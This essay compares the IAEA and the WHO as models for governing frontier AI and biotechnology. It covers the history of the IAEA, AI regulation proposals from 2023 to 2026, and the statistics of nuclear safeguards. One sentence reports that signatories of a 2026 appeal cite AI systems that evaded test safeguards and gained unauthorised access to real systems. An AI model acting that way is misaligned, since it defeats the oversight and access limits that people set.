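# International agencies as a model for governing AI and biotechnology: lessons from the IAEA and the WHO

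## Why are the IAEA and the WHO taken as models?

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) in the twelve years after the Second World War. The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The WHO coordinates international work on health, including the response to diseases that cross borders. Politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies now cite one or both as precedents for governing advanced artificial intelligence. The comparison is also relevant to biotechnology, where a method that helps produce a vaccine may also help produce a more dangerous virus.

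### What an international agency is

An international agency is an organisation that states create by treaty and run jointly. The founding treaty, sometimes called a statute or constitution, sets the agency's purposes, its organs and the limits of its powers. Sixty-one states signed the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) in July 1946, and it entered into force on 7 April 1948. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that seventy states signed the *Statute of the IAEA* (1956) on 26 October 1956. The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957. States join an agency by accepting its treaty, and they can also leave. A member of the IAEA needs only to give written notice.

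In both agencies, an assembly of all the members meets every year, approves the budget and has a say in who leads the staff. A smaller board governs between assemblies, and the two founding treaties fill it differently, which matters for the design of any new body. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board of Governors gives seats to the ten members most advanced in atomic technology and to the most advanced member of any region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects twenty-two more. The leading nuclear states therefore sit on the Board almost permanently. The WHO reserves no seats. Its Health Assembly elects thirty-four members for three-year terms, taking geographical balance into account, and each sends a person with technical qualifications in health.

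A secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director General, does the daily work. Both founding treaties forbid these officials to take instructions from any government, and forbid governments to try to instruct them. Money comes from members' mandatory dues, called assessed contributions, and from voluntary gifts. An IAEA member that falls two years behind with its dues loses its vote, unless the General Conference accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control.

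### Rules, verification and enforcement

The WHO's Constitution allows the Health Assembly to issue both binding rules and advice. The Assembly can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention binds only the members that accept it through their own constitutional procedures. In a few technical fields, including quarantine and the naming of diseases, the Assembly can instead adopt regulations, which bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set period. Because a government consents by staying silent, the WHO does not have to wait for every member to ratify the regulations, but only in these fields. On any other health matter, the Assembly can make recommendations, which are not binding.

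The IAEA also has both binding and voluntary rules. A state that signs a safeguards agreement is legally bound to open its nuclear material to inspection. The agency's safety standards apply to its own operations and the projects it assists, and to other activities only when the states concerned ask for them. A call for "international standards" on AI can mean either kind of rule, and how much a government gives up by agreeing depends on which is meant.

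Verification means checking, by agreed technical means, whether a state or company does what it has promised. Enforcement means making it comply, or penalizing it for refusing. The IAEA has considerable powers to verify but modest powers to enforce, and its Statute sets out the steps from one to the other. An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it calls on the state to fix it and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state still fails to act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. These penalties mainly affect countries that depend on the agency's help.

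Heavier penalties are a matter for the Security Council, the fifteen-member UN body with the main responsibility for international peace. Its decisions bind every UN member, and it can impose economic sanctions or authorise the use of force. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and any of them can veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. No country has a veto on the IAEA's Board, which decides most questions by simple majority. The Board can therefore find against a state even if one of these five countries objects, but that country can then veto action by the Security Council.

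In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) uses the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the international ban on those weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in breach, but Russia backed Syria, and stricter measures stalled in the Security Council. Wasil still considers the inspectors' work valuable because it gives governments evidence from a body they trust. That seems right, but only up to a point. States can use such evidence to impose sanctions or trade restrictions on their own, but whether they do so depends on their interests at the time.

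### Inspection and alarm

The IAEA has two functions, a combination that Bechhoefer and Stein thought helped to set it apart from other international organisations. It must spread the benefits of atomic energy by helping members obtain materials, equipment and training, and it must ensure, so far as it can, that this help serves no military purpose. To do the latter, it uses safeguards, a system of records, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. Where safeguards apply, the Statute grants inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. Safeguards require the state's agreement, which most states have given because of the 1968 Non-proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states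 and promises the others civil nuclear technology.

The WHO has a far wider mandate than the IAEA. Its Constitution lists twenty-two functions, including fighting epidemics, promoting mental health, setting standards for medicines and naming diseases. Its main legal instrument for outbreaks is the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that may cross borders. Governments report threats, WHO staff assess the reports, and the Director-General may formally declare a public health emergency of international concern. The WHO has much less power than the IAEA to investigate for itself. Under its Constitution, it gives emergency aid when a government requests or accepts it, and the Director-General gains direct access to national health departments by agreement with the members.

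Much of this contrast comes from what the two agencies deal with. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and take large industrial plants to produce. Inspectors can weigh these materials and check the result against the operator's records. No one can keep an inventory of a virus, because it copies itself, travels with its host and may first appear where nobody is watching. A state that diverts uranium also does so deliberately and hides it, whereas a state with an outbreak is usually its victim, though it still has a motive to keep quiet because news of disease reduces its trade and travel. The IAEA's method therefore depends on a measurable material and on states' consent to intrusive inspections, while the WHO's depends on governments noticing outbreaks early and reporting them against their short-term interest.

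### Dual-use technology, frontier AI and compute

Nuclear energy, biotechnology and AI are all dual-use technologies, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Enrichment plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The two uses are even closer in biology, because researchers who want to stop a pathogen often have to grow it and study what makes it spread. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. The fields also overlap. Wasil's list of AI misuses includes a state using an advanced system to develop new biological weapons. Banning any of these technologies would also sacrifice its benefits, so the founders of the IAEA built an agency that offers help and asks for checks in return.

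Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on specialised chips, which repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. Engineers measure the total compute for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step.

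People who look for a counterpart to uranium in AI usually settle on compute. Advanced chips are physical objects, expensive and hard to make, and some of the proposals that Wasil describes would have an agency monitor them and verify that their owners use them safely. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. An opinion piece, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), gives rough figures of 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity for the United States, 15 for China and about 5 for the European Union. This concentration explains why a regime built on chips looks feasible to some people and why it would need the United States and China above all. A trained model, however, is a file that anyone who holds it can copy almost for free, which makes it more like a pathogen than like plutonium.

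### The comparison since 2023

The nuclear analogy entered mainstream politics on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. The three witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023). According to the Associated Press (2023), Altman and Marcus both wanted a regulator for AI, preferably an international one, and Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent. Altman argued that the chip supply chain made such a body feasible. Marcus compared the regulator he proposed to the US Food and Drug Administration. Montgomery opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI.

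Much of the exchange recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* concerned a national regulator rather than an international body like the IAEA. Senator Lindsey Graham's model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. Altman agreed that AI developers should need a licence and that an agency should be able to take it away. When Graham raised China, Altman replied that the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set of controls had global effect. The IAEA inspects plants that national authorities have already licensed, but it cannot close them, as a national regulator can within its own borders. Anyone who asks for an "IAEA for AI" may have either licensing or inspection in mind, and in 2023 Altman seems to have wanted some of both.

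In 2025 Altman warned that too tight an approach to regulation could hold the United States back in the AI race, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI's Altman tells leaders regulation 'urgently' needed* (2026) recalls. But on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he returned to the idea of an international agency, saying that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", as quoted in NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026). He wanted such a body above all to respond rapidly as circumstances change. He urged haste because he thought early versions of superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at the most demanding work, might be only a couple of years away, Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. Coordination and rapid response are closer to what the WHO does in an outbreak than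 to the slow accounting of nuclear inspectors, so the IAEA is an imperfect match for the functions he described.

On 17 September 2026, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), which presents nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before and urges it to do the same for AI. Four days later, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with the leaders of eighteen other countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre likened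 the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and creates no agency. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the first signatories, which matters because the IAEA relies on the Council for enforcement. The Council held a session on the dangers of AI the same month, but its mandate for peace and security kept the discussion narrow, according to IPS Journal's critical commentary *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The commentary adds that many members did not want the Council to intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

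Altman's most recent proposal relies more on the companies. In an article with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, he called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. He also called for companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026), a news agency report of 1 December, adds that OpenAI wants a common yardstick based partly on perplexity, a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text. Nuclear inspectors already have a common measure, kilograms of known materials. In AI, according to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model warrants extra caution, but they share no benchmark.

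All of these appeals face a historical objection. Wasil notes that the IAEA required a consensus that the danger was real. The atomic bombs of 1945 had made that danger plain, but experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV in February 2026 that only a disaster on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear accident would jolt leaders into acting. The September appeal suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least about public statements, since its signatories cite AI systems that have already evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It is harder to say whether governments would go further and accept inspectors.

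Parts of the IAEA and the WHO might suit AI or biotechnology, but neither agency is likely to suit them as a whole. The functions that might transfer are inspection, standard-setting, incident reporting, public warnings, and technical help offered in exchange for checks. Whether each would work depends on what an inspector could measure, why a government or company would report its own accidents, and what would happen when a powerful state refused to cooperate.

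## How was the IAEA created?

The IAEA, which opened in Vienna in 1957, had far less power than the agency the United States had proposed in 1946. The 1946 plan would have put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international ownership. After it failed, governments settled for an agency that would inspect an industry owned by states. They did not agree until the 1970s that inspections should cover all of a country's nuclear material, and they applied this only to countries without nuclear weapons.

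### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of abolishing nuclear weapons and controlling nuclear energy. The US State Department prepared for the talks through a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power authority. Its expert consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection would not be enough if national governments ran the industry. David Fischer points out in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) later rested on the opposite assumption. Fischer helped to negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked at the agency for more than two decades, so his book is an insider's account, though often a critical one.

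The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and every plant able to make bomb material. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the report's consultants mistakenly believed nobody could turn into a weapon (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

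Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new Commission, made the plan harsher. He presented it on 14 June 1946, saying "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment. His version would have returned mining and refining to private companies and started with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn, having given up little.

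Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then organise controls. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet Union added a system for inspecting national nuclear programmes. In Fischer's view, it resembled the later NPT, except that it would also have covered the two superpowers. The United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate.

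In December 1946 ten members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Stalin had launched an all-out bomb programme after Hiroshima, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to an essay in Asterisk by the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud. The United States was hedging too. In the summer of 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing even industrial nuclear information with other countries. Washington also arranged with Britain and Canada to buy almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc.

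A foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. That seems a fair description of Oppenheimer's group, but less so of the governments, which, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, were negotiating largely for propaganda by mid-1946. It is harder to say whether a gentler approach would have worked. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Washington to approach Moscow directly, and the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, did the same in 1945. Fischer thinks these may have been missed chances but doubts that Stalin would have responded. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

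Baruch made the veto the main point of dispute, although Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had little strategic value. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

### Atoms for Peace

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. Fischer writes that by then nobody could have verified whether either superpower had a secret stock of weapons, so abolition no longer looked practical. American companies also feared losing the civil nuclear market to British and Canadian competitors.

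President Dwight Eisenhower offered a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed an agency to which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and fissile material, the forms of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency would guard this material and distribute it for peaceful uses. If the nuclear powers gave enough, neither superpower would have enough left for a decisive surprise attack. Eisenhower said governments could begin the plan without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, the issue on which Baruch had failed.

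In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that the speech was also meant to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from military uses of nuclear energy and shape the emerging world order. It failed as a disarmament measure, and Fischer calls it a "technical fix" for a political problem. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

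The Soviet Union at first refused to take part unless all sides renounced nuclear weapons. The United States went ahead without it and in early 1955 began drafting a statute with Britain, France and the uranium producers Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. They planned to found the agency first and invite other countries afterwards. In July 1955, two years after Stalin's death, the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined in February 1956, and the enlarged group of twelve wrote most of the present Statute in eight weeks.

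### What each side gained

A member state's only legal duty was to pay its dues. It faced inspection only if it accepted the agency's help or consented to inspection under another arrangement, and none of the nuclear powers had to open its own plants. The United States got inspection rules modelled on its own bilateral agreements and, later, an American as the first Director General. The Soviet Union got a clause that sent security questions to the Security Council, where it had the veto that Baruch had tried to avoid. Poorer countries got a promise that the agency would consider their special needs.

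India led the resistance to inspection. Its chief delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause that let the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium, arguing that the "23 gentlemen in Vienna" on its Board would then dominate any country that accepted help. India also opposed inspections of natural uranium, since countries with their own reserves would escape them. Inspection would also follow the material through each later use, so a country that accepted help once might never be free of inspection. Several other developing countries compared the rules to neo-colonialism. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, shared India's view on natural uranium.

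These objections were partly self-interested, because India planned to use natural uranium in its own reactor and France wanted to keep its military options open. The complaint about unequal treatment was still fair, and critics have repeated it ever since. The United States, Britain and Canada defended most of the inspection clauses, but India secured wording that limited the agency's rights to those relevant to a particular project.

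India also devised the formula that reserves seats on the Board of Governors for the most advanced nuclear countries and for regional leaders. The Statute at first counted five countries as the most advanced, which everyone took to mean the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The regional seats went to Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Two more seats rotated among lesser uranium producers, and one went to a supplier of technical help. The General Conference elected the other ten of the 23 members. The Board has since grown to 35 members but still follows this formula. It tied the countries with the most advanced industries to the agency and gave the main developing regions a permanent voice.

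The conference on the Statute opened in New York on 20 September 1956, with 82 states taking part. Amendments needed a two-thirds majority, so the draft changed little. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed an addition that would allow the agency to inspect any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked it to. Some delegates wondered why any government would ask to be inspected, but the conference accepted the clause, which later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT. The conference approved the Statute on 23 October, and it took effect the following July, once 26 states had ratified it.

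### Wide powers and weak practice

On paper, the agency could send inspectors and also approve the design of nuclear plants and the methods for reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel. But Fischer writes in *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, that by 1957 none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had given it looked likely to be carried out soon.

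The bank of nuclear material never operated on a serious scale. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Almost none of it went to Vienna, and the agency never needed a store or guards. Suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, partly because members of the US Congress wanted to choose who received American material. By the end of 1959, the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

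A larger setback came in 1958, when the United States let EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of six Western European states, inspect the material and equipment it supplied to them. The US government wanted to bind West Germany to its neighbours, and the IAEA had no working inspection system to offer. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. In Fischer's view, it also led the Soviet Union to withdraw its support for the agency and side with India against strong safeguards, because Moscow no longer expected international inspection of West Germany, the country it distrusted most.

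The Board spent 25 meetings debating whether to hire the first staff for its safeguards division. In January 1959 it approved inspections of a small Japanese research reactor, for which Canada had in effect donated the fuel to break the deadlock. General rules followed in 1961, but they covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of heat output. The accompanying rules for inspectors greatly weakened the Statute's provision for access at all times, because governments received at least a week's notice of a normal visit and could reject individual inspectors. The first inspection took place in 1962, when the agency checked the design of a research reactor in Norway.

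### The Non-proliferation Treaty

The superpowers changed their minds when other countries began to build bombs. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, and in March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, according to Asterisk. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow looked for common ground on arms control, and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. The existing safeguards could not do this because they mostly covered single plants or fuel deliveries. A country could run an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one beside it.

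Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they would get access to civil nuclear technology, and the states that had already tested weapons promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

This exchange is unequal. A state without the bomb promises never to acquire one and accepts inspectors. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to disarm, but with no deadline, and they accept no compulsory inspection. All five later opened some civil plants to inspectors voluntarily. France and China stayed out of the treaty at first, as did India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so the other members could withhold renewal if the nuclear powers did too little to disarm. They gave up that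 chance in 1995 by agreeing to make the treaty permanent.

In 1971 the agency settled the terms of a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, for states joining the treaty. Under this kind of comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons places all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, not just the items it has imported. Most inspections were soon made under such agreements, which gave the agency its main task. But governments restricted inspectors' access inside plants even more tightly than under the earlier rules. This fits Röhrlich's conclusion that the regime grew out of the instruments states would accept, not the most foolproof ones.

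### How long it took

| Year | Step | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | – |
| 1946 | Baruch presents his plan | 1 |
| 1949 | The UN Atomic Energy Commission ends its work; the Soviet Union tests a bomb | 3 |
| 1953 | Eisenhower gives the "Atoms for Peace" speech | 4 |
| 1956 | The New York conference approves the IAEA Statute | 3 |
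| 1957 | The Statute takes effect | 1 |
| 1961 | The Board adopts its first general safeguards rules | 4 |
| 1962 | The agency carries out its first inspection | 1 |
| 1968 | States sign the NPT | 6 |
| 1970 | The NPT takes effect | 2 |
| 1971 | The agency settles the model agreement, INFCIRC/153 | 1 |
| 1974 | India tests a nuclear device; exporters tighten their rules | 3 |
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme | 17 |
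| 1997 | The Board approves the Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access | 6 |

The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima and did not have a model for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material for another fourteen years. The main cause of delay was the time it took for both superpowers to want an agency, and then for both to want it to inspect. Drafting the Statute took much less time, with governments agreeing on it only fifteen months after the Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955.

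Several of the later steps followed a shock, such as India's nuclear test or the discovery in Iraq. Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when things went well and gave it a larger role when they went badly. This pattern is awkward for those who, like Altman, want an AI agency soon, because AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima to start the process.

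### Promotion and control

The IAEA's double task drew criticism before the agency existed. In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complained to his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that "Atoms for Peace" would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles was doubtful, and Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain to him that Molotov understood the technical side better. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this spread, the best reply it could give was that "ways could be found". American officials faced the problem again in 1956. According to the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, success in promoting nuclear energy tended to harm the effort to control it.

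The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civil nuclear aid has made countries more likely to seek the bomb. India is the best-known example. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Bhabha had wanted uranium for this reactor free of inspection. Promotion also created demand. Many governments decided to start nuclear programmes because of a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, where France published the technology of reprocessing, until then a closely guarded secret.

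Defenders of the policy reply that the technology would have spread anyway. By 1951 Norway and the Netherlands, neither of which had taken part in the American bomb project, were already running a joint reactor that could produce plutonium. John Hall, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in 1956 that if the United States withdrew, countries would turn to suppliers who cared less about misuse. This is a good argument for attaching conditions to reactor sales, but a weaker defense of publishing reprocessing methods, which gave away knowledge without conditions.

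Another reply is that political motives matter more than technical means. Fischer estimated in 1997 that 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple nuclear device, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the disadvantages and decided against the bomb. This shows that civil technology rarely leads to weapons, but Fuhrmann could still be right that it makes them more likely. The harder problem for his argument is that a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help, which makes it difficult to separate cause from effect.

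The objection applies more to the bilateral deals than to the agency. Most of the IAEA's own help has been for small projects that use radiation and radioactive isotopes in fields such as medicine and farming, and it has arranged few reactors. France supplied Israel's Dimona reactor and reprocessing technology directly, after French leaders agreed in 1956 to help Israel acquire the bomb. But the agency has also required safeguards in return for its help less often than the Statute suggests. The Board soon stopped treating ordinary technical assistance as a formal "Agency project", so most of it came without safeguards.

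A body that both promotes and polices an industry may have a conflict of interest. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member state to keep its nuclear safety regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The IAEA still does both jobs, through separate departments under one Director General.

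## How do nuclear inspections work?

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards carries out nuclear inspections. It has about 870 staff, including about 275 inspectors who regularly visit nuclear sites, according to the IAEA's Bulletin. In 2025 the department made nearly 3,000 checks on the ground, at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news article, takes these 2025 figures from the agency's safeguards statement for that year. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds that the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua counts 191 states, probably because it includes North Korea, which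 has a safeguards agreement in force but admits no inspectors.

Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 50 days per inspector. The workload has grown faster than the number of visits. An American Nuclear Society fact sheet lists 3,011 visits at a time when only 183 states had agreements and the agency covered 1,314 sites.

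Inspectors try to detect when a state diverts nuclear material from peaceful use, soon enough for other governments to act. They cannot stop the diversion themselves. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states from trying, although it accepts that nobody can really measure this effect.

### How much material, and how soon

To plan its checks, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material would matter. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 per cent of that isotope. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

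These quantities allow for the material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so a finished bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else, and leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. The detection goals roughly follow these conversion times.

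| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds, not yet used in a reactor | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes if the uranium is natural) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

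Monthly inspections give the least warning when a state holds plutonium metal. If it had finished its other preparations, it could make the bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors might not notice the missing metal for a month. Monthly checks give more warning when the material needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb. This is one reason many governments worry when a country stockpiles highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, even under inspection.

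The agency can also respond formally when inspectors miss the goal. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025, inspectors could no longer check Iran's highly enriched uranium. By the end of July, the agency was reminding Iran that the one-month goal had passed and that verification was overdue (IAEA, 2026). It also asked for a special report on the uranium and new design information for the damaged plants.

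### The state's declaration

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state begins by sending the agency a list of all its nuclear material. A national authority reports every later change, such as an import, a shipment between plants or the production of plutonium in a reactor. Full safeguards begin when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover mines and ore-processing plants. A state may ask the agency to exempt small amounts of nuclear material.

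A larger gap exists for military uses that the NPT does not ban, mainly submarine reactors. A state may remove material from normal safeguards for such a reactor if it promises not to use the material for weapons and makes an arrangement with the agency. Inspectors then lose sight of material that might be suitable for a bomb while it is being used this way.

The state must also describe its plants, sending preliminary information as soon as it decides to build one and more as the design develops. It fills in a questionnaire about the layout, how material moves through the plant and how the operator accounts for it. Inspectors compare the answers with the building, ideally during construction, because a hidden pipe is much easier to find before it is covered in concrete.

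The agency uses these drawings to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones for which the operator keeps separate accounts, and to decide where to take measurements. It also lists the equipment the plant needs to run. If inspectors later find a new tank or a missing pump, they can ask the operator to explain the change.

### How many items to check

Nuclear material in a reactor or storage facility mostly comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans. Inspectors can count these, much as they could count AI chips. But they also need to know that each item's contents match its label, and they rarely have time to test every item.

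Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 1.6 kilograms of plutonium in each. To get 8 kilograms, a state would have to empty five cans, and it might leave dummies in their place. Inspectors choose some cans at random and test them. Let N be the number of cans, d the number of dummies and n the number of cans tested. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n cans out of N, and C(N − d, n) of these contain no dummies. The chance of finding at least one dummy is therefore:

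1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

With N = 100 cans, d = 5 dummies and n = 45 cans inspected, the chance of finding at least one dummy is about 95 per cent. The state escapes detection only if all five dummies are among the 55 cans that the inspectors leave alone. The chance is 55/100 for the first dummy, then 54/99 for the second, 53/98 for the third, 52/97 for the fourth and 51/96 for the fifth. Multiplying these fractions gives about 0.046, or a 4.6 per cent chance of escaping detection.

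With 20 tests, the inspectors' chance of detecting the diversion would be 68 per cent, and with 10 it would be 42 per cent. Inspectors need to find only one dummy to expose the diversion, so testing fewer than half of the cans makes detection nearly certain. This advantage disappears if each can holds a lot of material. If each held 8 kilograms, the state would need to empty only one, and 45 tests would give inspectors only a 45 per cent chance of finding it. They would have to test nearly every can to be nearly certain of detection.

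The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which cans the inspectors will choose and that the test always detects a dummy. States can make both assumptions false. One method the IAEA lists is to borrow material from another plant for the inspection. Inspectors can respond by visiting both plants at the same time or arriving at short notice.

Another way to divert plutonium is to take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans, which also yields 8 kilograms. Inspectors would then be sure to pick a short can, but it would still hold 95 per cent of its plutonium, and a quick radiation test might not detect the difference. Inspectors therefore test many items roughly and a few very precisely, sometimes by sending a sample to a laboratory.

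### Material unaccounted for

Precision matters even more in plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess used fuel. There the material is a gas, powder or liquid, and nobody can count it. The operator periodically measures everything in a material balance area and compares the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, this figure would be zero. In practice it rarely is, because material sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from this figure alone whether material has been diverted.

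If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If this is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, even an honest operator would have a discrepancy larger than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three.

To keep the risk of falsely accusing an honest operator at 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 130 kilograms. For the apparent loss to have a 95 per cent chance of exceeding that threshold, the true loss would have to be about 260 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. Inspectors using annual accounts alone could not reliably detect the loss of enough plutonium for ten bombs.

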